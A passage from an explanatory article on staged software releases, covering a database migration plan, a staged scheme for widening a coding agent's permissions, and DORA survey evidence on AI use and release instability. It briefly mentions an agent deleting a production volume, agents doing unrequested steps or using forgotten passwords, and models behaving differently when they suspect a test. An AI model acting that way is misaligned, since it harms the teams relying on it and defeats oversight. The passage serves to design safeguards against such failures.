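| 5 | Stops saving to the old columns | Copy the newest addresses back |
| 6 | Deletes the old columns | Restore a backup |

Through step 4, the old columns remain complete, so the shop can return to the old version without losing an address. Step 3 must wait until step 2 has reached every machine. Otherwise, a machine still running the old version could save an address only in the old columns after the copying finished.

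Only step 6 destroys anything that customers rely on. The shop can let an agent do the first five steps and have a person approve the sixth, perhaps a month later. But an agent asked to "move addresses to a new table" might do all six at once, so each step should be a separate task. The agent might also stop halfway and leave two copies of every address. Later features might then treat the copies inconsistently, which would be a small version of the problem in the document editor Proof. The team needs to decide which copy is official at each step and set a date for deleting the other.

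Staged deployment is least effective against poor structure. The shop's original address columns would have passed every stage, because they caused no errors and did not hurt performance. They made later features slower to build, which no canary measures. A slow release still helps somewhat, because a data model is easier to replace when only 1% of customers have used it. But the team would have to question the design during that period, and good results on the dashboard would give it little reason to.

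### Widening an agent's permissions in stages

The PocketOS agent deleted a volume by running a command itself, and such commands never go through a release process. A team can limit them by also releasing the agent gradually. In the scheme below, the fifty developers from the earlier example give an agent 500 tasks a day. The required numbers come from the rule of three.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Requirement for the next stage | Failure rate this supports |
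|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read code and logs, and propose changes | 300 tasks with no dangerous proposal | Below 1% |
| Sandbox | Edit and run anything on a copy, without production passwords | 3,000 tasks with no unrequested deletion and no attempt to get out | Below 0.1% |
| Limited production | Make changes to one service that the team can reverse | 30,000 tasks with no serious failure, before adding another service | Below 0.01% |

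The first stage would take less than a day, the second six working days and the third sixty. People would have to judge the proposals in the first stage, which is feasible for 300 but not for 30,000. Software could check most of the sandbox runs by comparing the files before and after.

An agent that has just passed the sandbox stage could still have a failure rate close to 0.1%, which would mean about 30 failures over the next 30,000 tasks. The team therefore has to be able to tolerate 30 failures during the limited stage. Deletions should take effect only after a delay, and the agent should have an hourly limit on how much it can change. Only a person should take actions that can't be undone, even after the agent completes all 30,000 tasks without a failure, because that record still can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

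The usefulness of the record depends on what the sandbox contains. If the test folder has no forgotten passwords, the test can't show whether the agent would use one. The team could leave a fake production token in an unrelated file and count any attempt to use it as a failure. Even then, some models behave differently when they suspect a test, which is another reason to keep the limits tight in the third stage.

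A serious failure should move the agent back a stage, just as a failed canary release triggers a rollback. A new model should start again in the sandbox, where the team can compare it with the old one on the same recorded tasks, as OpenAI does.

### AI use and the stability of software delivery

The best-known research on whether AI makes releases less stable comes from DORA, a Google research programme on how organizations deliver software. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. In the previous year's survey, AI use was associated with lower throughput (less software delivered). In 2025 it was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability.

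DORA, quoted by RedMonk (2025), estimates that if two people have the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report more instability. Google Cloud (2025) offers the plausible explanation that more changes lead to more failures without strong automated testing and fast feedback. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity to cope with the higher volume of changes.

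But the survey doesn't establish that AI causes the instability. DORA could adjust only for differences it had measured. Managers who push hard for speed may both encourage AI use and cut corners on testing, and a team with an unstable product may turn to AI to help fix it. The data are also self-reported, and developers who have just adopted a new tool may pay more attention to failures. The survey is even weaker evidence about coding agents, because 61% of the developers surveyed had never used one, according to the journalist Jennifer Riggins in Coelho's interview.

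Newer figures are weaker evidence. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) relays several from DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI. One is a rise from 5% to 6% in the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a failure needing a fix or rollback, but this is a value in a financial model rather than a measurement. The post also gives increases of 242% in incidents per pull request and almost 60% in monthly incidents. These two figures probably come from different data, because if both described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, which contradicts the finding that AI increases output.

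*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that there will be no 2026 survey to settle the matter. The more recent company data from He and colleagues showed no rise in the share of changes that developers reversed. But the number of changes had tripled, so a constant failure rate would mean three times as many failures.

A company could get better evidence by introducing agents to its teams in stages, in random order, and using the teams still waiting as the control group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6%, it would need about 8,000 releases in each group, and more if failures cluster in certain teams. Detecting a rise in catastrophic failures from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 releases in each group.
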